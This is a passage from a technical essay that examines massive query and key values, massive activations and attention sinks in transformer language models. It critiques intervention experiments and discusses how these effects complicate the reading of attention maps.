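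Distance could also matter. The prompts for the factual questions are one or two sentences long, while a film review can run to hundreds of words. Chiang and Yogatama found that masking the 16 slowest channels in Llama-3.1-8B did harm only when the answer was far from the question. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because the logic problems are short and the models failed those too.

### What the intervention changes

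The intervention replaces each token's largest entry, which is not always a massive value. Every query has a largest entry, even in heads where no channel passes the threshold of five times the average. Some heads have several massive channels, and the intervention removes only one per token. The formula also compares signed entries, so if a query had entries of 20 and −25, it would replace the 20 and leave the −25, which is larger in magnitude.

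Removing the largest entries can also change where a head attends without removing any information about ordinary words. In the slow pair that Barbero and colleagues examined in Gemma 7B, for example, an ordinary token's query is about (−4.1, 11.3) and its key about (11.2, −3.5). Suppose 11.3 and 11.2 are the largest entries in the two vectors and both are set to zero. The dot product for an ordinary token goes from −85.5 to 0. If the start marker's key, (−2.5, 1.3), is unchanged, its dot product goes from 24.9 to 10.3. The gap between the two scaled logits then shrinks from 6.9 to 0.64, so the factor by which the pair raises the start marker's attention weight relative to an ordinary token's falls from about 1,000 to about 1.9. A head that had given ordinary tokens very little weight would start to mix in their value vectors.

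Disrupting only the prompt can also skew attention between prompt tokens and generated tokens. In the earlier example, a channel adds about 35 to every logit, which cancels in the softmax. If the cache holds overwritten keys for the prompt and intact keys for the tokens generated since, the channel adds about 35 only to the logits of generated tokens, and the head would attend almost entirely to the model's own output. In a head where the channel's contribution is negative, attention would shift toward the prompt instead.

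The mismatch does not affect the first token of an answer, because all the keys that token depends on have undergone the same replacement. It would therefore harm one-word answers least and long solutions most, whatever kind of knowledge they require. This follows from the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, but nobody appears to have measured how much of the damage comes from the mismatch. Repeating the test with the same replacement in both stages would show this, though Jin and colleagues expect that to break the model more thoroughly. If they are right, the channels serve language modelling in general and not only the use of context.

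Their control is too mild to settle the matter. If an entry is close to zero, replacing it with an average near zero changes almost nothing, whatever role its channel plays. Even twenty such replacements can change far less than replacing one massive value. The formula for the control also lacks an absolute value, so "smallest" could mean the most negative entries. In that case, the control would have removed some large channels without harm, which would count against the view that large channels matter because of their size. Jin and colleagues more likely meant the entries closest to zero.

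### When the prompt contradicts stored facts

A more direct test puts the two kinds of knowledge in conflict within a single question. Jin and colleagues told a model, for example, that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the real facts. Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50 percent when intact and well above that when their massive values were disrupted.

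Jin and colleagues interpret this improvement to mean that the model can no longer process the misleading context and is left with what it learned in training. The improvement is better evidence for their claim than the collapse on GSM8K, because general damage would normally make a model worse. Both conditions use the same question format, so the difference can't come from comparing unlike tasks.

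A disrupted model could also improve by answering "yes" more often, if "yes" is the correct answer to most of the questions, as it is in the New York example. Reporting scores separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and "no" would test this. Another test would reverse the setup, so that the prompt corrects something the model has learned wrongly. If disrupted models ignore context, disruption should lower accuracy on this version.

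It is also unclear whether the 50 percent score reflects random guessing, as Jin and colleagues suggest. A model would get the same score if its answers matched the false claim for half of the cities and contradicted it for the other half. In that case, the disruption might weaken the influence of one sentence in the prompt without removing the ability to use context. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that model components do not contribute exclusively to either contextual or parametric knowledge. This makes it less plausible that overwriting a set of channels could remove one kind of knowledge and leave the other intact.

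### Rounding the weights

Jin and colleagues also compared three quantization methods on Llama3-8B. AWQ protects the weights it identifies as important. SmoothQuant rescales activations and weights so that large activations lose less precision. GPTQ doesn't specifically protect large values. With AWQ and SmoothQuant, the model performed well on all tasks. With GPTQ, it kept only about 75 percent of its original accuracy on GSM8K and AQUA-RAT, while its scores on factual questions about cities, sports and celebrities stayed about the same.

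This pattern is compatible with their claim, but the comparison doesn't isolate queries and keys, because all three methods also round the weights that produce value vectors and those of the feed-forward layers. AWQ and SmoothQuant choose what to protect according to the inputs of each weight matrix, so the large channels they deal with directly are mostly in those inputs, while a large query channel is an output. SmoothQuant rounds weights and activations to 8 bits, whereas GPTQ and AWQ usually round only the weights, often to 4 bits, so AWQ is the fairer comparison with GPTQ.

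Small errors can again accumulate over a long solution. If rounding made each step fail 5 percent of the time, the model would get a one-step question right 95 percent of the time, but a six-step problem only 74 percent. GPTQ could produce the reported pattern in this way without affecting massive values more than other values. A better test would keep the rest of the model at full precision and round only the queries and keys, with and without protection for their largest channels. The cache experiments described earlier did this for keys, but they didn't compare contextual with factual tasks.

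### The same test with and without RoPE

A small independent replication in 2026 used the original Llama-2-7B and a DroPE version, from which Gelberg and colleagues had removed RoPE before briefly retraining it. It counted massive values with the usual threshold of five, averaging over ten texts. To measure the effect on perplexity, it zeroed all the massive query and key channels. For the tasks, it replaced only the largest channel in each head with the mean. The arrows show task scores before and after this replacement.

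| Measure | With RoPE | After DroPE |
|---|---|---|
| Massive query channels | 1,475 | 901 |
| Massive key channels | 1,497 | 1,332 |
| Massive channels in value vectors | 174 | 177 |
| Perplexity, intact | 1.30 | 1.49 |
| Perplexity, massive channels zeroed | 1,508 | 23 |
| Perplexity, random channels zeroed | 1.31 | 1.49 |
| Cities, 200 questions | 89.5 → 57.5 | 79.0 → 88.5 |
| Sports, 100 questions | 60 → 52 | 73 → 67 |
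| IMDB, 100 reviews | 44 → 5 | 30 → 15 |
| Passkey, 20 trials | 100 → 0 | 60 → 60 |

After DroPE, the model had 39 percent fewer massive query channels but only 11 percent fewer massive key channels. Most massive values therefore persist without rotation, as expected if they are part of the learned weights. Massive query values decreased in nearly every layer, though one early layer had more than before.

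Zeroing the massive channels, which make up about 1.1 percent of the original model's query and key channels, left it almost unable to predict text, as measured by perplexity. Zeroing the same number of random channels had almost no effect. But the random channels are mostly of ordinary size, so this control can't separate the effect of the massive channels' size from the effect of anything else that distinguishes them.

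The DroPE version depends on its massive channels much less than the original does, though the perplexities exaggerate the difference. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Zeroing the channels increased that loss by 7.1 in the original and by 2.7 in the DroPE version, a ratio of 2.6. The replication instead compares the percentage increases in perplexity, which gives a ratio of 82. The original also had more channels zeroed, about 2,970 compared with 2,230.

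Some of this robustness is expected, because without rotation the part of a channel that all keys share cancels at every distance, so removing it does no harm. But the DroPE version also had billions of tokens of extra training. Attributing its robustness to the absence of RoPE would require comparing it with a third model that had the same extra training but kept RoPE.

The intact model's perplexity of 1.3 is unusually low. It means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 77 percent on average. The sample texts included excerpts from famous novels such as *Moby Dick*, which the model may have partly memorised, so the results may not apply to ordinary text.

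The replication reports that the original model lost an average of 94 percent of its score on the contextual tasks and 25 percent on the factual ones, in line with Jin and colleagues. That contrast largely disappears when scores are measured above chance. The model's score fell from 39.5 points above chance to 7.5 on Cities, a loss of 81 percent, and from 10 to 2 on Sports, a loss of 80 percent. On IMDB, a contextual task, both intact models scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so many of their outputs were probably unusable before any disruption.

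The two versions differ most clearly on the passkey task. After disruption, the original succeeded in none of 20 trials and the DroPE version in 12, a difference too large to be chance. The DroPE version's success rate was 60 percent before and after disruption, but with 20 trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. It is also unclear why the DroPE version improved on Cities when it lost its largest channels. The channels may have interfered with its answers, but a shift in how often it answered "yes" could produce the same result. All of these results come from one pair of models.

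### Controls for size and for the change in logits

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) comes closest to controlling for size. It studies retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text. Bayram hid a random five-character passphrase in about 4,000 tokens of text from old books and asked the model, OLMo-2-7B, for it at the end. He then zeroed 16 of the 128 channels in 30 retrieval heads and repeated the test 200 times. He chose the channels by the size of the weights that produce the query, by rotation speed or at random.

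Zeroing the channels with the largest query weights left accuracy at 100 percent, as did zeroing random channels, but zeroing the slowest channels lowered it to 88.5 percent. Zeroing the 32 slowest channels lowered accuracy to 17.5 percent, while zeroing 32 random ones left it at 98 percent. The difference between slow and large-weight channels was clearer in Qwen2.5-7B, where zeroing the 16 slowest reduced accuracy to 31 percent and zeroing those with the largest weights had almost no effect.

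These results suggest that rotation speed matters more than size for retrieving distant information. If so, massive values might matter for retrieval because they lie in slow pairs, and a small channel in a slow pair might matter just as much. But Bayram ranked channels by their weights, not by the queries that the model computes. A channel with modest weights can still produce large values if those weights align with a direction that all tokens share, or if the model adds a large bias, as Qwen2.5 does. So the channels he zeroed as the largest may not have been the massive ones.

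He also changed only a few dozen heads, whereas Jin and colleagues changed all of them. In Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing slow channels in 30 percent of the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and zeroing them in all the retrieval heads lowered it by 97.5 points. Finding no effect in a subset of heads is therefore weak evidence that the model can do without large channels in every head.

It is hard to match the size of this change by deleting other channels, because a head usually has few channels as large as a massive one. Suppose one channel of a query has a value of 10 and the other 127 have values of 1. Deleting the large channel changes the query by a vector of length 10, and matching that length would require deleting 100 ordinary channels. Adding random noise of length 10 would be more practical. Spread over all 128 channels, the noise would change each by about 0.9, which is nearly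 as large as the ordinary values themselves. If this damaged the model as badly as removing the massive value, the size of the change alone could explain the collapse.

Changes of the same length can still affect attention differently. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) points out that neither the query's size nor the key's directly measures what a channel contributes to the logits, and uses their products instead. In one head of Qwen2.5-0.5B, channels 26 and 58 stand out by this measure. They form one slow rotary pair under the half-split layout for a 64-channel head. The product alone doesn't measure the effect on attention either, because a contribution that is equal for all keys cancels in the softmax.

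The best quantity to match is therefore the spread of the change across keys. For each query, researchers could measure how much removing the massive channel changes each key's logit, then scale noise in the other channels until it produced changes with the same standard deviation. If removing massive values still did more harm, then either massive channels carry something that ordinary channels don't, or the pattern of the changes matters as well as their size. If both disturbances did equal harm, massive values would be important only because removing them changes attention so much.

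Such a control would also test the claim that massive values have a special link to contextual knowledge. If noise of equal strength also hurt GSM8K and passkey retrieval much more than factual questions, the difference would reflect how fragile the tasks are. The claim would be supported only if removing massive values widened the gap between the two groups beyond what the noise produces. The tasks should have the same format, such as a two-choice question whose answer is either stated in the prompt or known only from training. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers, without asking it to write anything, would avoid counting broken output as a failure to understand.

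## How massive values relate to massive activations and attention sinks

In the Gemma 7B head described earlier, one large slow pair gives the start marker about 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Massive values can therefore help create attention sinks. Sinks also tend to occur at tokens with massive activations, which are extreme values in the residual stream. The similar names can cause confusion. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper by Jin and colleagues as research on massive activations, although that paper is about queries and keys.

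### Where each one occurs

Massive values usually affect most tokens in a prompt, whereas massive activations occur at only a few, mostly the first token and delimiters such as full stops and newlines. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a common definition, which requires a single entry to exceed 100 and be at least 1,000 times the median. Small models show the same pattern at lower values, so a fixed threshold misses it.

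A sink is a pattern in the attention weights. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, count a head as having a sink at some position if the average weight on that position exceeds 0.3. Llama-2-7B has all three phenomena:

| | Massive values | Massive activations | Attention sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Query and key channels | Residual stream channels | Attention weights |
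| Tokens affected | Most | A few | A few, usually including the first |
| Measure | Channel norm over the prompt, relative to the head's average | Size of a single entry | Average weight on one position |
| In Llama-2-7B | About 1.4 query channels per head | Present from layer 2 to layer 31 of 32 | At the first token in 93 percent of heads |

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that in Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward part of layer 2 adds the extreme values, and the feed-forward part of layer 31 cancels them with values of the opposite sign. Attention in the first two layers therefore runs before any massive activation exists. Since Jin and colleagues saw bands of massive values from the first layer onwards, massive activations can't be the original cause of the bands.

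Different factors also determine which channels contain massive activations and which contain massive values. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and the versions had none of their three largest residual channels in common. RoPE makes the channel numbers of massive values more predictable.

### From a massive activation to a sink

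Massive activations at the first token start with the causal mask, which lets that token attend only to itself. Each head therefore passes on the token's own value vector, and the attention part of a layer applies the same linear transformation to the first token in every prompt. Sun and colleagues found that this moves the token's vector towards a direction that one or two early feed-forward parts amplify strongly. In a few channels, the output of these feed-forward parts grows with the square of the vector's component along that direction. In Llama-2-7B, 99.65 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary develop massive activations when placed first. Delimiters can develop them in the same way because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

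Later layers add much smaller amounts to these channels, so the extreme values persist. Before each attention part, a step called RMSNorm rescales the token's vector h to a fixed length. With D channels in the residual stream, and leaving out a learned factor per channel, it computes

RMSNorm(h) = √D · h / |h|

Suppose a token's vector has D = 4,096 channels, two of which hold 1,000 and 500, while every other entry is 1 or −1. The vector's length is about 1,120, so RMSNorm multiplies each entry by 64/1,120. The two large entries become about 57 and 29, and the others become about ±0.06. If a second token has the same two large entries but the opposite sign in every other channel, the two normalised vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.993. They are almost indistinguishable, even though they differ in 4,094 of their 4,096 channels.

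The head multiplies this nearly constant vector by its key matrix. If w₁ and w₂ are the rows of the matrix for the two large channels, the key is about 57w₁ + 29w₂ whatever the token was. A sink forms if this key gets much higher scores with the head's queries than ordinary keys do. If its score were 10 higher than that of each of 999 other tokens, it would get 96 percent of the attention. In other heads, the queries match ordinary keys at least as well, and no sink forms.

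The fixed key can be small. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* found that the first token's key in Llama 3 8B is unusually short. Ordinary queries and keys have negative dot products on average, so a short key gets more attention because its dot product with a query is close to zero. A token with an enormous vector in the residual stream can thus have one of the smallest keys in the head. A key that small can't have a large entry in any channel, so the sink token's key lacks the massive values found in the head's other keys.

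Shi and colleagues found that sinks emerge in the layer right after the one that produces massive activations, which is consistent with the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

### Two sink tokens in a Phi-1 head

Jonasson shows how a single rotary pair can separate sink tokens from the rest. He studied pair 12, a rotary offset feature and the largest pair in its Phi-1 head. In a text of more than 800 tokens, this head has two sinks: the end-of-text marker at position 0 and the first newline, at position 204.

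At distance zero, the mean query and mean key in this pair have a dot product of about −35. Dividing by √64 gives a contribution of −4.4 to the logit. Only the two sink tokens' keys have a positive dot product with the mean query. In Jonasson's plot, both keys lie close to the origin, in the direction of the mean query.

Even if a sink key contributed zero, the pair would give it about 80 times the weight of an ordinary token near the query, and an even larger multiple of the weight of a distant one. The sink keys also rotate relative to the query, but slowly. A key that started exactly aligned with the query would contribute a positive amount for 1,571 tokens, about twice the length of Jonasson's text.

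This account and the one from Sun and colleagues may describe two stages of the same process. Massive activations often occur at a start-of-text marker or a newline, and normalisation would explain why the keys of these tokens are similar. The head would then use pair 12 to distinguish those keys from ordinary ones. Jonasson didn't examine the residual stream, so this connection is untested in Phi-1.

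### Separating sinks from massive activations

Sun and colleagues tested whether either phenomenon requires the other by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Their sink ratio is based on how many heads give the first token a large share of attention.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
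|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention and feed-forward part | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation, with input normalisation only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Function applied to each entry separately instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

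The extra normalisation limits what each part can add to the residual stream. It made the largest activation about seven times smaller but hardly changed the sink ratio. With the function in the fourth row, one extreme entry can't shrink all the others. This removes a step in the mechanism above, but the model still formed more sinks than the baseline.

In the last row, by contrast, the model was not trained on predictions early in a text, and sinks became much rarer while massive activations grew tenfold. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens by taking attention away from distant ones.

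Massive activations are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sinks, although models with the usual design may use them to create sinks. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also reports a strong sink without large activations, in a model whose residual vectors were much shorter. In a small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) replaced the plain sum in the residual stream with a weighted selection of earlier layers' outputs. The largest activation fell by 60 percent, while the attention on sinks rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202.

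### Making a later token behave like the first

If sinks and massive activations start with a token that can attend only to itself, making a later token attend only to itself should produce both. Kiya and colleagues tested this on the 16th token of 64-token texts, applying the restriction in every layer of five trained models. In a separate test, they gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. They left out the start marker in both tests. The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink before and after each change.

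| Model | First token, key rotation changed | 16th token, forced to attend to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1 → 92.7 | 0.7 → 84.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2 → 91.3 | 0.1 → 74.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7 → 79.3 | 0.0 → 50.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4 → 75.5 | 0.0 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4 → 15.3 | 3.7 → 15.1 |

Massive activations appeared at the 16th token in all five models, though both the activations and the attention sink were weaker in Mistral. The token kept its usual rotation, so a model can create a sink without the first position's rotation.

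Kiya and colleagues suggest that massive activations depend on a position receiving a single value vector instead of a mixture. To test this, they used texts that repeat one token, so that every head passes on the same value vector however it distributes its attention. On these texts, Llama-3.2-3B developed massive activations at every position, even though its attention stayed spread out. Inserting a different token early in the text stopped massive activations from forming after it. The result was consistent in three of the five models, but in Mistral and Pythia it depended on the choice of tokens.

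The key-rotation test is weaker evidence about RoPE than the paper's title suggests. In a 64-token text, a key can move by at most 63 positions. In Llama-2-7B, that rotates by less than 5 degrees any pair that doesn't complete a turn within the model's context window. If these models use one of these slow pairs to pick out sinks, as Phi-1 does, the intervention would have barely affected that mechanism. Kiya and colleagues say that their test doesn't rule out every contribution from RoPE, since it changed only the first token's key.

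### A sink circuit without RoPE

GPT-2 gives stronger evidence that sinks don't need RoPE, because it uses learned position vectors instead. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced its sink to three components. One is the query bias b, a learned constant vector included in every query. It adds b · k_n to the query's dot product with the key k_n of token n, so a key that aligns with b scores highly for every query.

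The first layer's feed-forward part turns the position vector for the first position into a signal with extreme values in residual channels 138, 378 and 447. The key matrix then maps this signal to a key that points in roughly the same direction as the query bias b. Signals from other positions produce keys that tend to point away from b.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this circuit on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, including ordinary language, mathematics and code. They averaged the attention weight from tokens in the second half of each text to the first position, over layers 4 to 11.

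| Change | Weight on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query bias removed | 0.251 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| Transformed signals of the first two positions swapped | 0.035 |
| Raw position vectors swapped at the same point | 0.557 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| Key weights for the three extreme channels set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random channels set to zero | 0.563 |

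The sink depends on the transformed position signal and hardly at all on the first word. Disabling the three extreme channels in the key matrix removed only about a third of the sink, so other channels must contribute too. Other models form sinks without a query bias, without feed-forward parts or without any position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures form sinks through different circuits.

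### Clamping the extreme residual channels

An intervention on three models also points to different circuits. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) set the three most extreme residual channels to zero or to their layer median throughout the network. In Llama-3-8B, average attention on the start marker fell from 0.675 to 0.049. Attention to the current and previous tokens barely changed, so the freed attention spread over the rest of the text. Fixing three random channels in the same way had almost no effect.

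The same intervention left the sinks of the other two models in place. Attention on the start marker rose from 0.547 to 0.550 in GPT-2 and from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia-410m. Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama uses RMSNorm and rotates all its query and key channels, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia use an older normalisation, LayerNorm, and Pythia rotates only some of its channels. But the three models also differ in size and training text, and only one represents the Llama design.

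The intervention also raised Llama's average loss per token from 3.2 to 14.1, which is worse than the 11.8 it would get by guessing evenly among its 128,256 possible tokens. The experiment shows that Llama's sink depends on these channels, but the damage to its predictions can't be attributed to losing the sink alone, because GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks and their predictions still became much worse.

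Li's GPT-2 result seems to conflict with that of Ran-Milo and colleagues. Both intervened on channels 138, 378 and 447, but only Ran-Milo and colleagues weakened the sink. Normalisation could explain the difference. Li held the channels at fixed values in the residual stream, which removes the extreme values before normalisation. The other channels then no longer shrink and can carry a stronger position signal to the keys. Ran-Milo and colleagues zeroed the key weights, which acts after normalisation, when the other channels have already shrunk. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, and the two experiments also used different texts and averaged over different sets of heads.

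### Why this doesn't settle the cause of massive values

These experiments show that sinks and massive activations can exist without RoPE. They don't refute the separate claim that RoPE makes large query and key channels line up at slow pairs. A model without RoPE whose large channels line up across heads would be a counterexample, but GPT-2 isn't one, since Jin and colleagues saw no such alignment in its queries and keys.

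GPT-2 shows that a model can have attention sinks and massive activations without visible bands of massive values. But the alignment between GPT-2's query bias and its first key could still involve large channels that differ from head to head, and the survey would have missed such channels.

RoPE can still affect how a model builds a sink. In Phi-1 and Gemma 7B, a slow pair can separate the sink from ordinary tokens at long distances because it rotates little. A fast pair would raise the sink's attention score at some distances and lower it at others. Training may therefore favour slow pairs for separating the sink from other tokens, which may be one reason some of them become large.

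### Gated attention as a possible test

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. It can come close by attending to a sink whose value vector adds little to the output. Gated attention can shut off a head more directly, by multiplying its output by numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token's residual vector.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared several gates in models with 15 billion parameters. Without a gate, the first token received 46.7 percent of the attention and the largest activation averaged 1,053 across layers. Gating each head's output reduced these figures to 4.8 percent and 94. Gating the value vectors instead reduced the largest activation almost as much, to 125, but left 29.7 percent of the attention on the first token. Qiu and colleagues say this version doesn't reduce attention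 to the first token, though by their figures that attention fell by more than a third.

Sun and colleagues confirmed the main result in their own models. One gate per head lowered the sink ratio from 46.0 to 6.4 percent and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186. A learned gate that was the same for every input lowered them only to 41.3 percent and 1,884, so the gate has to respond to the text to replace a sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), researchers still have a poor understanding of how gating prevents sinks during training.

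Nobody appears to have removed massive values, massive activations or attention sinks and measured both of the others. The two gating studies and Li's experiment did not measure the norms of query and key channels. Jin and colleagues overwrote massive values but measured task performance instead of sinks. The DroPE replication counted massive values after RoPE was removed but did not report sinks or massive activations.

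This would be fairly easy to test with models trained on the same text with and without gates. Massive values should be much rarer in the gated models if they exist mainly to create sinks, but about as common if they mainly lower the scores of distant tokens or match content. The models that Sun and colleagues trained with extra normalisation could also be used to check whether massive values persist when massive activations shrink but sinks remain.

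## What the concentration means for interpreting attention

Researchers often study a language model by looking at where its heads attend, usually with an attention map. This is a grid of the attention weights from each token to the earlier ones. A high weight can have several causes. Suppose a text begins "Anna Anna" and a head gives 90 percent of the second token's attention to the first. The head may be matching identical words, attending to the previous token, or using the first token as an attention sink, and the map would look the same in each case.

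Researchers can tell these cases apart by comparing a head's attention maps across many texts, if the head does only one thing. High weights would fall on matching words wherever they appear in a content head, along a diagonal in a previous-token head, and in the first column in a head with a sink. But some heads mix these patterns, like the Gemma 7B head that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start marker.

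In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool from the AI company Anthropic for browsing a head's attention across many texts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found an early head with three unrelated behaviours. It attends from one part of a split word to another, from a newline to an earlier newline, and from the last three digits of a year such as 1776 to the first digit. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the model splits every year up to 1999 in the same way. They had not seen this limit in the attention maps of ordinary text.

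### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights don't reliably show which words a model's answer depends on. They mainly tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with an attention layer before the output. They reasoned that if the weights explain the answer, the words with the highest weights should also affect the output most. They measured a word's effect by removing it and by computing the gradient, which shows how strongly a small change to the word would change the output.

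The attention and gradient rankings agreed only weakly. Their correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was about 0.44 for film reviews. For posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.07 for one topic and 0.21 for the other.

Jain and Wallace also replaced the weights while keeping everything else fixed. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", but they found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same output. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1.

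Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that weights chosen separately for each text aren't a real alternative, because no trained model had produced them. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. To test whether attention mattered, they trained networks that had to weight every word equally. On news topics, the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needs attention for this task, so results on it can't settle the dispute. For recognising diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

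They then trained a single network to match the original's answers on all texts while using weights as different as possible. The network did this, but its weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's without changing the answers more. They also tested various weights by imposing them on a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores.

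| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on the anaemia task, the original weights were much more useful than the alternative ones, so they contained information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that because alternatives exist, researchers should be cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account of a decision. In their view, whether attention explains a decision depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful to the model's computation or only plausible.

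A result from Jain and Wallace suggests why a word's attention weight can differ from its importance. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that handles each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients for film reviews rose from about 0.44 to 0.67. In a recurrent network, the vector at one word also contains information about neighbouring words, so a weight on that vector isn't simply a weight on the word.

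The same happens in a transformer after the first layer. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. The attention map is accurate, but a reader couldn't guess the reason for the high weight from the word "a".

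Both sides in 2019 asked whether the weights explain the output. Recent studies of language models also examine the question of what produces the weights. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe Claude 3.5 Haiku completing a text about Aunt Sally with her name. They don't find it useful to say that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", since this leaves open why it attended there. Like Luger and colleagues, they use attention maps to form hypotheses and test them by changing the model's inputs or internal vectors. Massive values matter for this newer question because they affect the weights through queries and keys.

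### Weighting attention by what a token contributes

For each token n, a head adds w_n f(x_n) to the residual stream, where w_n is the attention weight and f(x_n) is the token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. A high weight therefore has little direct effect if f(x_n) is close to zero. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of w_n f(x_n) instead of the weight alone.

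Suppose a head gives the start marker a weight of 0.84 and an earlier copy of the current word a weight of 0.11. If their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 4, the start marker contributes a vector of length 0.084 and the earlier copy one of length 0.44. The copy contributes about five times as much despite its much lower weight. Accounting for vector length matters most for attention sinks, because their value vectors have lengths near zero, as *TriAttention* notes.

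Length alone can still mislead. Two tokens that contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both look important, but their contributions cancel. Lengths also include any part that all the transformed vectors share, which the head outputs wherever it attends because the weights sum to one. Subtracting the average transformed vector before measuring lengths removes this shared part. With or without this subtraction, value lengths don't show why a token received its weight, so they can't correct for the effects of massive query and key channels.

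### Why unlike keys can look almost identical

To find out what a head distinguishes, researchers often compare its keys by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. One large channel that all tokens share can hide the differences between them. Suppose a head has four channels and these four keys:

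| Token | Key | Key minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (10, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 1, 0) |
| dog | (10, 2, −1, 0) | (0, 2, −1, 0) |
| Paris | (10, −2, 0, 1) | (0, −2, 0, 1) |
| Rome | (10, −2, 0, −1) | (0, −2, 0, −1) |

The cosine between "cat" and "dog" is 103/105, or 0.98, and the cosine between "cat" and "Paris" is 96/105, or 0.91, so all four keys look alike. If the shared value were 30 instead of 10, both cosines would be at least 0.99. Subtracting the average key, (10, 0, 0, 0), changes the cosine to 0.6 for "cat" and "dog" and to −0.8 for "cat" and "Paris", so the animals and the cities form two clear groups.

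Real heads can be just as concentrated. If all vectors have the same length, the average cosine between two randomly chosen ones is the square of the concentration ratio R. A ratio of 0.98, about the average that *TriAttention* reports for Qwen3-8B, therefore gives an average cosine of 0.96 between the vectors of tokens that may be unrelated.

In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel found a similar problem in the residual stream of models such as GPT-2 and BERT. A few "rogue dimensions", often only one to three, dominated cosine similarity but were not the ones that mattered most for the models' behaviour. Subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation corrected the problem. Because this result concerns the residual stream, it is a precedent for queries and keys but not direct evidence about them.

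Luger and colleagues subtracted averages from queries and keys to study a head that attends from a country to places outside it. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98 percent of the time. After subtraction, a country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. Subtracting the averages helped to describe the pattern, and the sentences confirmed it independently, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the pattern the averages would have hidden if left in.

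Subtracting averages can also remove information that the head uses. The average query gives some keys higher scores than others, which affects the attention weights, and RoPE can turn the part that all keys share into a preference for certain distances. Subtracting that part from the keys of a previous-token head would remove much of what makes it attend to the previous token. Subtraction is therefore suitable for comparing the content of tokens but not for explaining a head's attention as a whole.

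### What the first singular direction describes

Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which a set of vectors is largest. For keys, the first singular direction is the unit vector v that maximises

Σ_n (k_n · v)²

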